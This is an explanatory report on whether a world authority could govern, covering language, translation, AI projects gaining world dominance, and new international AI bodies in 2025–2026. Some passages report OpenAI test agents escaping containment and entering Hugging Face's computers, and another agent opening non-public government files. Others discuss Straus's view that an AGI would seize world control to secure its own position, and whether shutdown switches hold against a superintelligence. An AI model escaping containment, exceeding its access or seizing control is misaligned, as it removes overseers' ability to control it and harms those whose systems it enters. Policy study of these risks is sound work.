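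- English-speaking countries should help pay for other people to learn the language. If they won't, others may compensate themselves by freely using the English material on the web.
- Broadcasters should subtitle foreign films instead of dubbing them, so that poorer children pick up English too.
- Each territory may require its own language in schools and public life, so that English doesn't replace it there.

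The first remedy depends on the goodwill of the countries that benefit. The other two are cheaper, and countries can adopt them without anyone's permission.

### Choosing a language by design

An artificial language would avoid giving one nation this advantage. In 1887 L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto, which has regular grammar and mostly European word roots. Several governments asked the League of Nations in the early 1920s to recommend teaching it in schools. Nitobe Inazō, a Japanese official of the League, attended an Esperanto congress in 1921 and reported favourably on it. But France, whose language still dominated diplomacy, opposed the idea, and its education minister banned Esperanto lessons in state schools in 1922. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation declined to recommend an artificial language in 1923.

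Even without French opposition, Esperanto would have had trouble. By de Swaan's measure, a new language has almost no value at first because its early learners have hardly anyone to talk to. Estimates of the number of Esperanto speakers today range from about 100,000 to two million. In the 1930s and 1940s, some people, including Winston Churchill, supported Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words. It was easier to introduce than a new language, but it left native English speakers with their advantage.

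Governments that control schools can overcome the slow start. Indonesia's nationalists chose Malay as the national language, although only a small minority spoke it natively. They passed over Javanese, which had far more speakers but would have favoured the largest ethnic group. About two-fifths of Indonesians knew the national language in 1971, and more than nine-tenths did by 2010. So a planned common language can spread within about 40 years, but Indonesia already had a government to spread it. A world authority that needed a common language before it could form would have no such government.

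### Machine translation

Translation software may let a world authority work without a common language. Developers often trained older systems on one pair of languages at a time, which required large collections of human-translated texts. A single large AI model can now translate among many languages, so the authority could add a language without finding interpreters for every pairing with the existing ones.

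Machine translation of text between major languages is now very good. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems annually, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best in most of the language pairs that human judges assessed. But quality drops for languages with little published text, because the models learn from existing text. Google Translate covers about 250 languages, including most people's mother tongue, but leaves out the great majority of the world's languages.

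Speech is harder to translate than text. Many systems first transcribe the speech, then translate the text and read out the result. Early mistakes carry through to the later stages, so if each stage is 95% accurate, the result is about 86% accurate. The system also has to decide when to start translating, because a German or Japanese speaker may leave the verb until the end of the sentence. In January 2025 researchers at Meta described a model that can translate speech from 101 languages, but into speech in only 36. In a parliament that relied on it, many members could give a speech in their own language but not hear the reply in it. In November 2025 Meta released another system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages, with fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them. This could help with transcription, but not yet with translating the text or reading it out.

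Parliaments and courts have been cautious about replacing human interpreters and translators with AI. By August 2025 the lower house of India's parliament offered interpretation in all 22 languages the constitution recognises, still using human interpreters while it developed AI tools. Szabo found all 24 interpreters' booths at the European Parliament still in use in June 2026. India's Supreme Court has used AI to help translate more than 30,000 judgments into local languages, but people check the translations and the English text remains authoritative. A wrong word in a judgment can send someone to prison, so courts will probably want a person to take responsibility for translations long after machines make fewer mistakes than people do.

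Better translation won't settle every dispute over wording either. In 1967 the Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text says "des territoires", which can mean all of the territories. Governments have argued over the difference ever since, because they could agree only on vague English wording. Rivals will also want to know who controls the translation software. American and Chinese negotiators usually bring their own interpreters, and neither side would rely on a system that the other could alter.

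Some evidence suggests that translation software makes people less keen to learn languages. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States from 2010 to 2023. Where more people used Google Translate, employers' demand for languages such as Spanish, Chinese and German grew more slowly, and so did translators' employment. But most people in the United States already speak English, and people elsewhere still want to learn it. English was the most popular language to study on the language app Duolingo in 135 countries in 2024.

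In theory, translation software weakens both mechanisms that spread English. If an earpiece lets someone who speaks only Turkish talk to everyone, learning English adds less to what they can do, and a speaker no longer has to choose the language that the least fluent listener knows best. English would still be useful for friendships, jobs and quick conversations, where a delay of a few seconds is annoying. English might therefore spread more slowly even as people understand each other better. That would help a world authority, because translation could reach the farmers and shopkeepers who never learned English.

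Machine translation would not by itself create the common public opinion that Mill wanted, because it can make foreign debates available without making people interested in them. Americans and Britons can read each other's newspapers without translation, yet most follow their own country's politics.

### What each level of power would need

A technical body can work with one language because it deals mainly with specialists. On international flights, pilots and air traffic controllers may use the local language, but they must also be able to use English. In 1996 a collision between two airliners near Delhi killed 349 people, partly because one crew had misunderstood the controller, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later required pilots and controllers to prove they were proficient in English. Few people object, because the rule saves lives and doesn't affect what language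 anyone speaks at home.

Inspectors need to work in more than one language, because a laboratory's notebooks and its staff's messages will be in the local language. With machine translation, an inspector can search a million pages for suspicious passages and then ask a human translator to check the few that matter, so an occasional mistranslation does little harm.

A skeleton authority that makes binding decisions would also have to be accountable to citizens, but they could control it through their own governments. Kymlicka thinks people already prefer this. In his example, Danes want to debate in Danish what Denmark should do about Europe, and show little interest in a Europe-wide debate about what Europeans should do. This arrangement suits an authority with few powers, because each country can debate in its own language whether to join.

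Kymlicka's solution is weaker if the authority can overrule a member. He opposed giving more power to the European Parliament because a Dane who disliked a decision would then have to persuade voters in every other country, instead of asking the Danish government to veto it. A skeleton authority without vetoes would have the same problem, though on far fewer subjects. It could publish its rules only in the languages of the organisations it regulates.

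A world parliament with general powers would need voters to understand why people abroad disagreed with them, and to keep accepting defeat on matters that affect them directly. India's example suggests that this is possible without a common language, but India's voters share national parties and decades of life under one government. The world has neither, though good translation could make up for part of that lack by the 2050s.

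Even then, Mill's conditions for a lasting federation would be hard to meet. He wanted no member to be much stronger than the rest. If two were, he warned, they would be "irresistible when they agree" and would struggle for dominance whenever they disagreed. The United States and China would still fit that description if they shared a language.

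## Whether whoever builds powerful AI first could become a world government

If one AI project became so powerful that nobody could refuse its orders, it could become a world authority without a treaty or a common language. Some people expect a world government to arise this way, as a by-product of AI research, without a constitution or a vote.

### Singletons

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. An ordinary world government is only one type. Bostrom gives several others:

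- A dictator could rule the world, as could a democratic republic.
- A superintelligent machine could be in charge. People might hardly notice it in daily life if it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security.
- All advanced cultures could come to accept the same basic values, in which case Bostrom would count them together as one agency.
- A moral code could spread by telling its followers to favour each other. Once enough people followed it, the rest would gain by joining, much as countries did with the Montreal Protocol.

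Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. The term is so broad that we can infer little from this about what life under one would be like. He bases his view partly on the long trend from bands to states, the kind of trend other researchers have used to predict a world government at dates between 2200 and 4000. But he also describes a much faster route, in which someone gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

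A skeleton authority would not be a singleton, because its members would keep their own taxes and armies and could defeat it if they combined.

### How an AI project could come to rule

In the Forethought research note *AGI and World Government* (2026), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill examine the faster route. They assume that developers can make an AGI reliably follow instructions, so the project that builds it has to decide whose instructions it follows. The project may write a constitution for the AI, but somebody has to interpret unclear passages and approve changes, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and every later system the project built.

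An intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence before rivals catch up. This gives the project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest the project might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It could also block other superintelligence projects through sabotage, persuasion or force. The project might choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

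This would not be a world state by Wendt's definition, at least at first, because it would have a monopoly on force without legitimacy, though the distinction would matter little to the people under its control.

Hadshar and MacAskill call the note work in progress, on a line of research they don't plan to continue, and they describe the list of abilities as speculative. They also say that progress might hit bottlenecks while competitors catch up, an AI that nobody controls might take over, or governments might respond together. The leading project's power would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the rapid improvement lasted, and how well the project could manage without outside suppliers. They conclude only that nobody can rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

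Some think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. A government with its own AI project would have to worry about other countries threatening to go to war or to cut off supplies for making chips.

### What Forethought recommends

Hadshar and MacAskill make six tentative recommendations. They claim only that the risk of an accidental world government makes each one more desirable.

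- A government should lead the project. Companies are not designed to hold political power, and a company's AI might obey its chief executive or largest shareholders. A government would probably take over a private project anyway, but in haste and without foreign partners.
- Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- Those governments should be democracies. The United States would probably refuse to give up enough power for a global democracy, and might go ahead alone if others insisted on one. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% did.
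- The arrangement should be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate. People will be better at designing a permanent one after more thought and with AI's help.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, weighted by more than the mere fact of being a country. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times an American's voting power.
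- Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and believable promises that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they may steal the models, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack.

The second recommendation, sharing control, would make the world government safer but also more likely. Hadshar and MacAskill say that a coalition would have more military power than one country and could include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to restrain.

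They use a calculation to illustrate the benefit of sharing. If each country's leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four risks are independent and that no country can seize the project alone. If safeguards against seizure by the host country had a one-in-four chance of failing, that country alone would add a 5% risk, about thirty times as much. The risks may also be correlated. A reader of Forethought's note on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home, so a single political movement might win in every member country.

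### The Intelsat precedent

The recommendations draw on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have developed the technology alone but chose to share it, both to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to stop the telephone company AT&T from setting up a monopoly that served only rich countries. Congress passed a law in August 1962, and two years later the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

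Each country's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the vote, which required some European support. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

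The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took the management of the system away from an American company.

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", also from Forethought, would give the United States 52% of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI should obey and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States would hold about 68% of the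 voting shares, enough to pass major decisions as long as two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and every founding government would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a similar mechanism that keeps data centres running only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. These safeguards might work well against an ordinary government, but it is much less clear that they would work against one with a superintelligence looking for ways around them.

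Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share control when it sees an advantage, and that a small group can agree quickly. But it is a poor guide to what would happen after the interim period. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence in return for early control. A lead in superintelligence, however, might keep growing. MacAskill wants permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, but by then the other members might have nothing left to bargain with. Forethought's Intelsat report concedes that a growing lead would make the United States less willing to make that trade.

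Intelsat also never had to stop its rivals. The Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971, and other countries later built their own. MacAskill's project would need a ban to keep its monopoly. Members would agree not to train AI systems using more than 10^27 operations without approval, a limit 1,000 times higher than MIRI's. Countries that refused to comply would lose all AI-related trade. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with several member countries could keep the technology from spreading at all.

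### Most of humanity without a vote

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the shares. Forethought itself calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to American control.

Hadshar and MacAskill also argue that a wider vote would add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, but going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This argument has some force when it comes to the variety of moral views, but people also want a vote to protect themselves, and a government that seven billion people can't remove has less reason to care what happens to them. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda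 and colleagues expect the effects of advanced AI to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak institutions, although richer countries are building most of it.

Wiblin (2026) told MacAskill in the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that some people online had called the plan dystopian. MacAskill admitted "a huge tension" between his fear of concentrated power and a project that concentrates it. He argued that the plan was much safer than an American project with no partners, because five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian.

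Bostrom would instead let people all over the world buy shares in the AI companies. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence. He estimates that inequality of influence, on a scale from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has all of it), would be about 0.96 under a national project and 0.90 to 0.92 under shareholding, which is very unequal in both cases. Shareholding would include rich people in every country and few poor people in any, though Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor. Shareholding would also leave a company and a government able to check each other, which may matter more than the small reduction in inequality.

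### Straus's claim that the AI would do it

All these plans assume that people will control the AI. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, expects an AGI to set up a world government of its own. He thinks it would improve itself so fast that no other AI could match it, and would take control to secure global stability and its own position. He calls AI a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last attempt, because he thinks people have failed to control their dangerous technologies in any other way.

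He doubts that instructions would survive once an AGI began to reprogram itself, so he would try to persuade it to leave people some freedom. His model is a federation, because it makes little sense for beings with such different abilities to vote as equals. A machine that could watch for very small dangers might need to place few general restrictions on people, but it might also create a totalitarian state worse than any in the past.

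Straus argues that if AGI is possible, it is inevitable, because anything possible will happen given enough time. That doesn't follow, because a possible event may never happen if its yearly chance falls quickly enough. Even if AGI is coming, he gives little reason to think it would want to govern or that arguments for human freedom would persuade it. Human federations last partly because their members can resist the central government. People who could not resist an AI would govern themselves only with its permission, which it could withdraw at any time.

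A commenter on Forethought's note on the online forum LessWrong thinks even an obedient AGI would end human rule, because the people in charge could upgrade themselves until they were no longer human, and an AI built to prevent this would be the real ruler.

### Whether one project could get far enough ahead

So far, leads in AI have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and four months later DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models were only months behind the closed ones.

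*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls it a misconception that one company would build AGI first and so control it, partly because open models keep improving outside any single company's control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that catching up is easier than leading, because followers can learn from the leader's models, and that current security can't stop a determined state from stealing them. It also discusses the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, in which case a superintelligence would still need factories and time before it could disarm anyone.

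But as Hendrycks and Khoja argued, a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does the research. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster on the day it builds AGI, and a rival builds its own six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

| Lead in calendar time | Research 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster |
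|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months of progress | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The rival would still be only six months behind on the calendar. The leader would have to turn its advantage into control of the world within those six months, before the rival's own research accelerated or its spies copied the models.

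The best recent analysis, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), models the loops through which better AI helps to produce still better AI. It estimated in September 2026 that these loops were not yet strong enough for research to accelerate in this way, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The outcome depends on how strongly each link in a loop responds to the one before it. In a simple loop, progress gets a limited boost if a 10% improvement leads to a further 8%, then 6.4% and so on, but the acceleration sustains itself if the 10% leads to 12% and then 14.4%.

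Their calculation is rough, and a strengthening loop could cross the threshold within a few years. They also acknowledge that AI might improve at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. In that case, a project could advance quickly in AI research and still be unable to run an economy or defeat an army.

### Why rivals might not wait

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first country to build superintelligence uses it to stop every other AI programme by force. Mutual assured AI malfunction relies on rivals acting before that happens, but they could also attack without an agreed strategy.

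*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that historians since Thucydides have seen shifts in power between states as a cause of war. It warns that an AI race could also push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons while they were unsure who was ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a digital version of the first-strike problem, in which whoever used AI weapons first might gain an irreversible advantage.

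Rivals would therefore probably oppose a slow and visible rise to world power. The attempt would be most likely to succeed if the last stage took weeks and happened out of sight in a data centre, or if rivals didn't believe in it until it was too late. Forethought's promises to outsiders are meant to reassure them, but a government can't easily trust a promise from a project that may soon be strong enough to break it without consequences.

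The winner might not be secure at home either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that a few company executives or officials could control these abilities and use them to stage a coup.

### Starting with too much power

A decisive lead in AI is the only route that could produce a world authority within a few years without the great powers' agreement. A skeleton authority would struggle to gain enough power to restrain the United States or China, whereas an AI project with such a lead would have that power from the first day, and its hardest problem would be giving most of it up.

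The usual safeguards would also be much weaker. Member states could restrain a minimal world authority by withholding money and soldiers, but an AI project whose machines did the work and the fighting would not depend on them for either. Its rulers would therefore feel little of the pressure that once led English kings to share power.

Any limits would therefore have to be in place before the lead became decisive, while other countries could still withhold chips or resist militarily. A skeleton authority that controlled the largest training runs could stop a project from gaining such a lead, provided that no member, even the most powerful, could exempt itself.

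## How far governments have moved towards an authority over AI

No international body can inspect a large AI training run today, let alone stop one. Governments set up several new bodies for AI in 2025 and 2026 and proposed more. Almost all of these are on the lowest two steps of the scale of powers, where states talk to each other or make rules for those that accept them.

### The United Nations and the Hugging Face incident

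In August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled how two new bodies would work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence about what AI can do and what harm it causes. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all member states can discuss these questions. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the Panel released a preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*).

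Neither body can make rules, so both are on step one. But a scientific panel can prepare the way for a treaty. The UN's climate panel began work in 1988 and published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. That convention set no binding limits on emissions, though, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

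During an OpenAI test in the same month as the Geneva meeting, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment and got into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site, although a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data.

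Guterres and the Chinese government were already promoting AI bodies before the incident, but it gave people who feared a loss of control a real case to cite. At the General Assembly in September, almost two-thirds of leaders raised AI in their speeches, according to an internal UN report that Regroup Playbook cites. Several of the new proposals concerned testing, incident reports and human control, all issues that such a case raises.

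The proposal with the most support came from Finland and Norway. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, signed their declaration on 21 September, and more than 30 countries later backed it. The signatories want developers to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability. The last task resembles MacAskill's idea of a convention that starts at a threshold. If "verification" came to mean inspection, the institution would reach step three. But the signatories have agreed only to explore it, and neither the United States nor China has signed.

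Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention usually states aims and sets up regular meetings, and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. Governments used this method for the ozone layer, with a framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Balakrishnan named the ITU as a model for setting standards and the IAEA for verification, but proposed starting with comparable tests and shared incident reports because countries don't trust each other. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations. Biometric Update points out that the proposal leaves open whether an international body would have any enforcement powers.

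Among other governments, Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Britain wanted global principles, Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria wanted an agreement on autonomous weapons. These proposals show interest, but their supporters haven't yet agreed on one text to negotiate.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wants national systems that work together, not one set of world rules, and he has not said that evaluators could enter a company against its government's wishes, so the proposal falls short of step three. The call is not an agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports no evidence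 that Washington or Beijing has committed to it. Guterres also wants a fund of about $3 billion to help countries build their own AI capacity, but the summit's closing declaration names no donors.

A year is very little time by the UN's standards. Governments first met in Geneva in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, and shortly before the Barbados summit they merely extended those talks to 2028.

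Guterres will not be there to push for his framework, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. At the start of December the Security Council still hadn't chosen a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, with 11 of the 15 votes, but two of the permanent members, who can veto a candidate, opposed her. Every other candidate also had at least one permanent member against them (Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*). Three permanent members opposed Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and would know more than most about inspection. The American ambassador has begun to talk about a caretaker. A late choice is still possible, since in 1981 the Council voted 16 times without a result before it found a compromise in December (Arab News' *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*).

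The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. The meeting is unlikely to produce binding commitments, but it should show whether governments are starting to support the same proposal.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are dealing with each other directly. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

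This vagueness matters because a warning channel is only useful if both sides know when to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI incident is harder to define. A company might take weeks to find out that its agents have broken into a foreign network, and its government might then prefer to say nothing. Washington and Beijing also have a poor record of using their existing channels. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

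On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US-China dialogue to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country has offered to let the other check its models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he described the rule as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The difference is large, since a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision but perhaps not a major one. VOA reports that the understanding appears in no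 written statement from the talks. It goes further than the one President Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which the White House put in writing but which dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither understanding restricts the development of AI. The American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the competition would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Pentagon has also announced plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

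Trump's statements seem to conflict. In his speech to the APEC leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and said that the United States would not allow it (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, as long as these didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements would be consistent if Trump accepts deals between the two leaders but rejects any body in which other countries have a vote. That position would allow step one and some of step two but rule out a skeleton authority.

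The president's views may matter less in the long run, because his term ends in January 2029. Some members of Congress want far stricter limits on AI. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the Senate could still block a treaty, whoever is president.

Trump, Xi and Putin also declared together in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). It is hard to infer anything from this statement. Reagan and Gorbachev first made it in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty to destroy some of their missiles. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

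### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than any other country in building an institution. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and Xi promoted it to APEC leaders that November as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community" (Reuters, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade*, 2025). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The number has since grown to 38, and the agreement came into force on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru.

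WAICO has a stronger legal structure than the UN's AI bodies. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that its Council should decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 did, 18 of them could carry a decision against the other eight. Few international security bodies let a majority overrule a minority this way.

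But WAICO has little to decide, and for now it belongs on step two. Its tasks are to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, train people, share good practice, and coordinate strategies and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. Magliveras suggests that it could one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, in which case members might have to obey rules they had voted against. That would formally put WAICO on step four, but none of the tasks he lists would let it inspect a laboratory, and a member that disliked a rule could leave with a year's notice.

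The Chinese government presents WAICO as a way to give poorer countries a share in AI and a say in its rules. This addresses a real complaint, since most countries have no large AI company and no influence over the existing ones. WAICO also serves China, whose companies want customers in those countries and whose diplomats object to American limits on chip exports. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. No G7 or European Union country was among the first 29 signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without having any authority. That is plausible for technical standards, because countries that buy Chinese systems will tend to adopt the standards that come with them. But this influence would not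 restrain a dangerous project in America or China.

The United States has its own club, Pax Silica, which aims to protect the supply chains for chips and AI. On 15 November ten countries, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). This group is close to the coalition that could offer chips in return for inspection. So far its members are using their position to protect technology from rivals, and they haven't asked anyone to accept inspectors as a condition of access.

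The two clubs could make a common authority harder to form, because each gives its members standards, suppliers and habits that fit badly with the other's. They could also make it easier, if the United States and China each brought their club's members into a later agreement. Singapore's government, which belongs to Pax Silica and is also promoting a UN convention, seems to be counting on something like the second outcome.

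### What the companies want

Several industry leaders have asked for international rules. During the summer Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backed a "global standards body", and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called for a new global organisation for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the American government to lead on shared standards for the most advanced systems. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who runs a campaign group that wants much stricter controls, says that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council in September that countries should cooperate on common testing standards.

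These proposals differ in how much power they would give an authority. A standards body would be on step two, and it would suit companies that now face different rules in every market. A deliberate slowdown would need something nearer to step three, because each company would want proof that its rivals, including those in China, were slowing down too. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose any slowdown. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips. Meta is less united than its chief executive's position suggests, since its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

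The leading AI companies could gain from strict rules, because they can afford expensive tests more easily than small competitors can. But that can't fully explain a request to slow down the work their own growth depends on.

Some AI companies have started to give independent evaluators the same access to their models that employees have. This is the closest thing to inspection of the most advanced systems, but it depends on the company's consent, and the evaluators do not answer to any international body.

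Governments can be much more forceful with companies on their own territory. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its most advanced models, after reports that someone had got around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. One government could therefore cut off the whole world from a leading AI system almost at once. An international authority would have to rely on Washington and Beijing to enforce its decisions in this way, at least at first, because it would have no other means of making a company obey.

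### Where each body stands

| Body or proposal | What it can do now | Step reached | Highest step it seems to aim at or allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Publish evidence and host talks | 1 | 1 |
| Finland and Norway's declaration | Nothing beyond its signatories' promise to explore an institution | 1 | 3, if verification includes inspection |
| Conventions proposed by Singapore and Türkiye | Nothing yet | None | 2, or 3 if Singapore's IAEA model is adopted |
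| Guterres's framework | Nothing yet | None | 2, or 3 if outside evaluators get a right of entry |
| WAICO | Coordinate civilian AI among its members | 2 | 4, for members only, if its Council makes binding rules |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Exchange warnings and testing methods | 1 | 2 |
| Pax Silica | Coordinate the protection of chip supplies | 1 | 3, if it made chip sales depend on inspection |

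The largest gap is at step three. Neither the United States nor China has offered to let international inspectors check its most advanced AI work. Steps four and five would be hard to reach without that offer, because inspectors have to find violations before a council can rule on them. No major power has offered to accept step five for itself in any field.

### What has moved governments before

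The kind of agreement governments reach has depended on the kind of shock, and accidents have mostly led to reporting rules. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it came into force in October. But the 1994 treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and gives no international inspector the right to close a plant.

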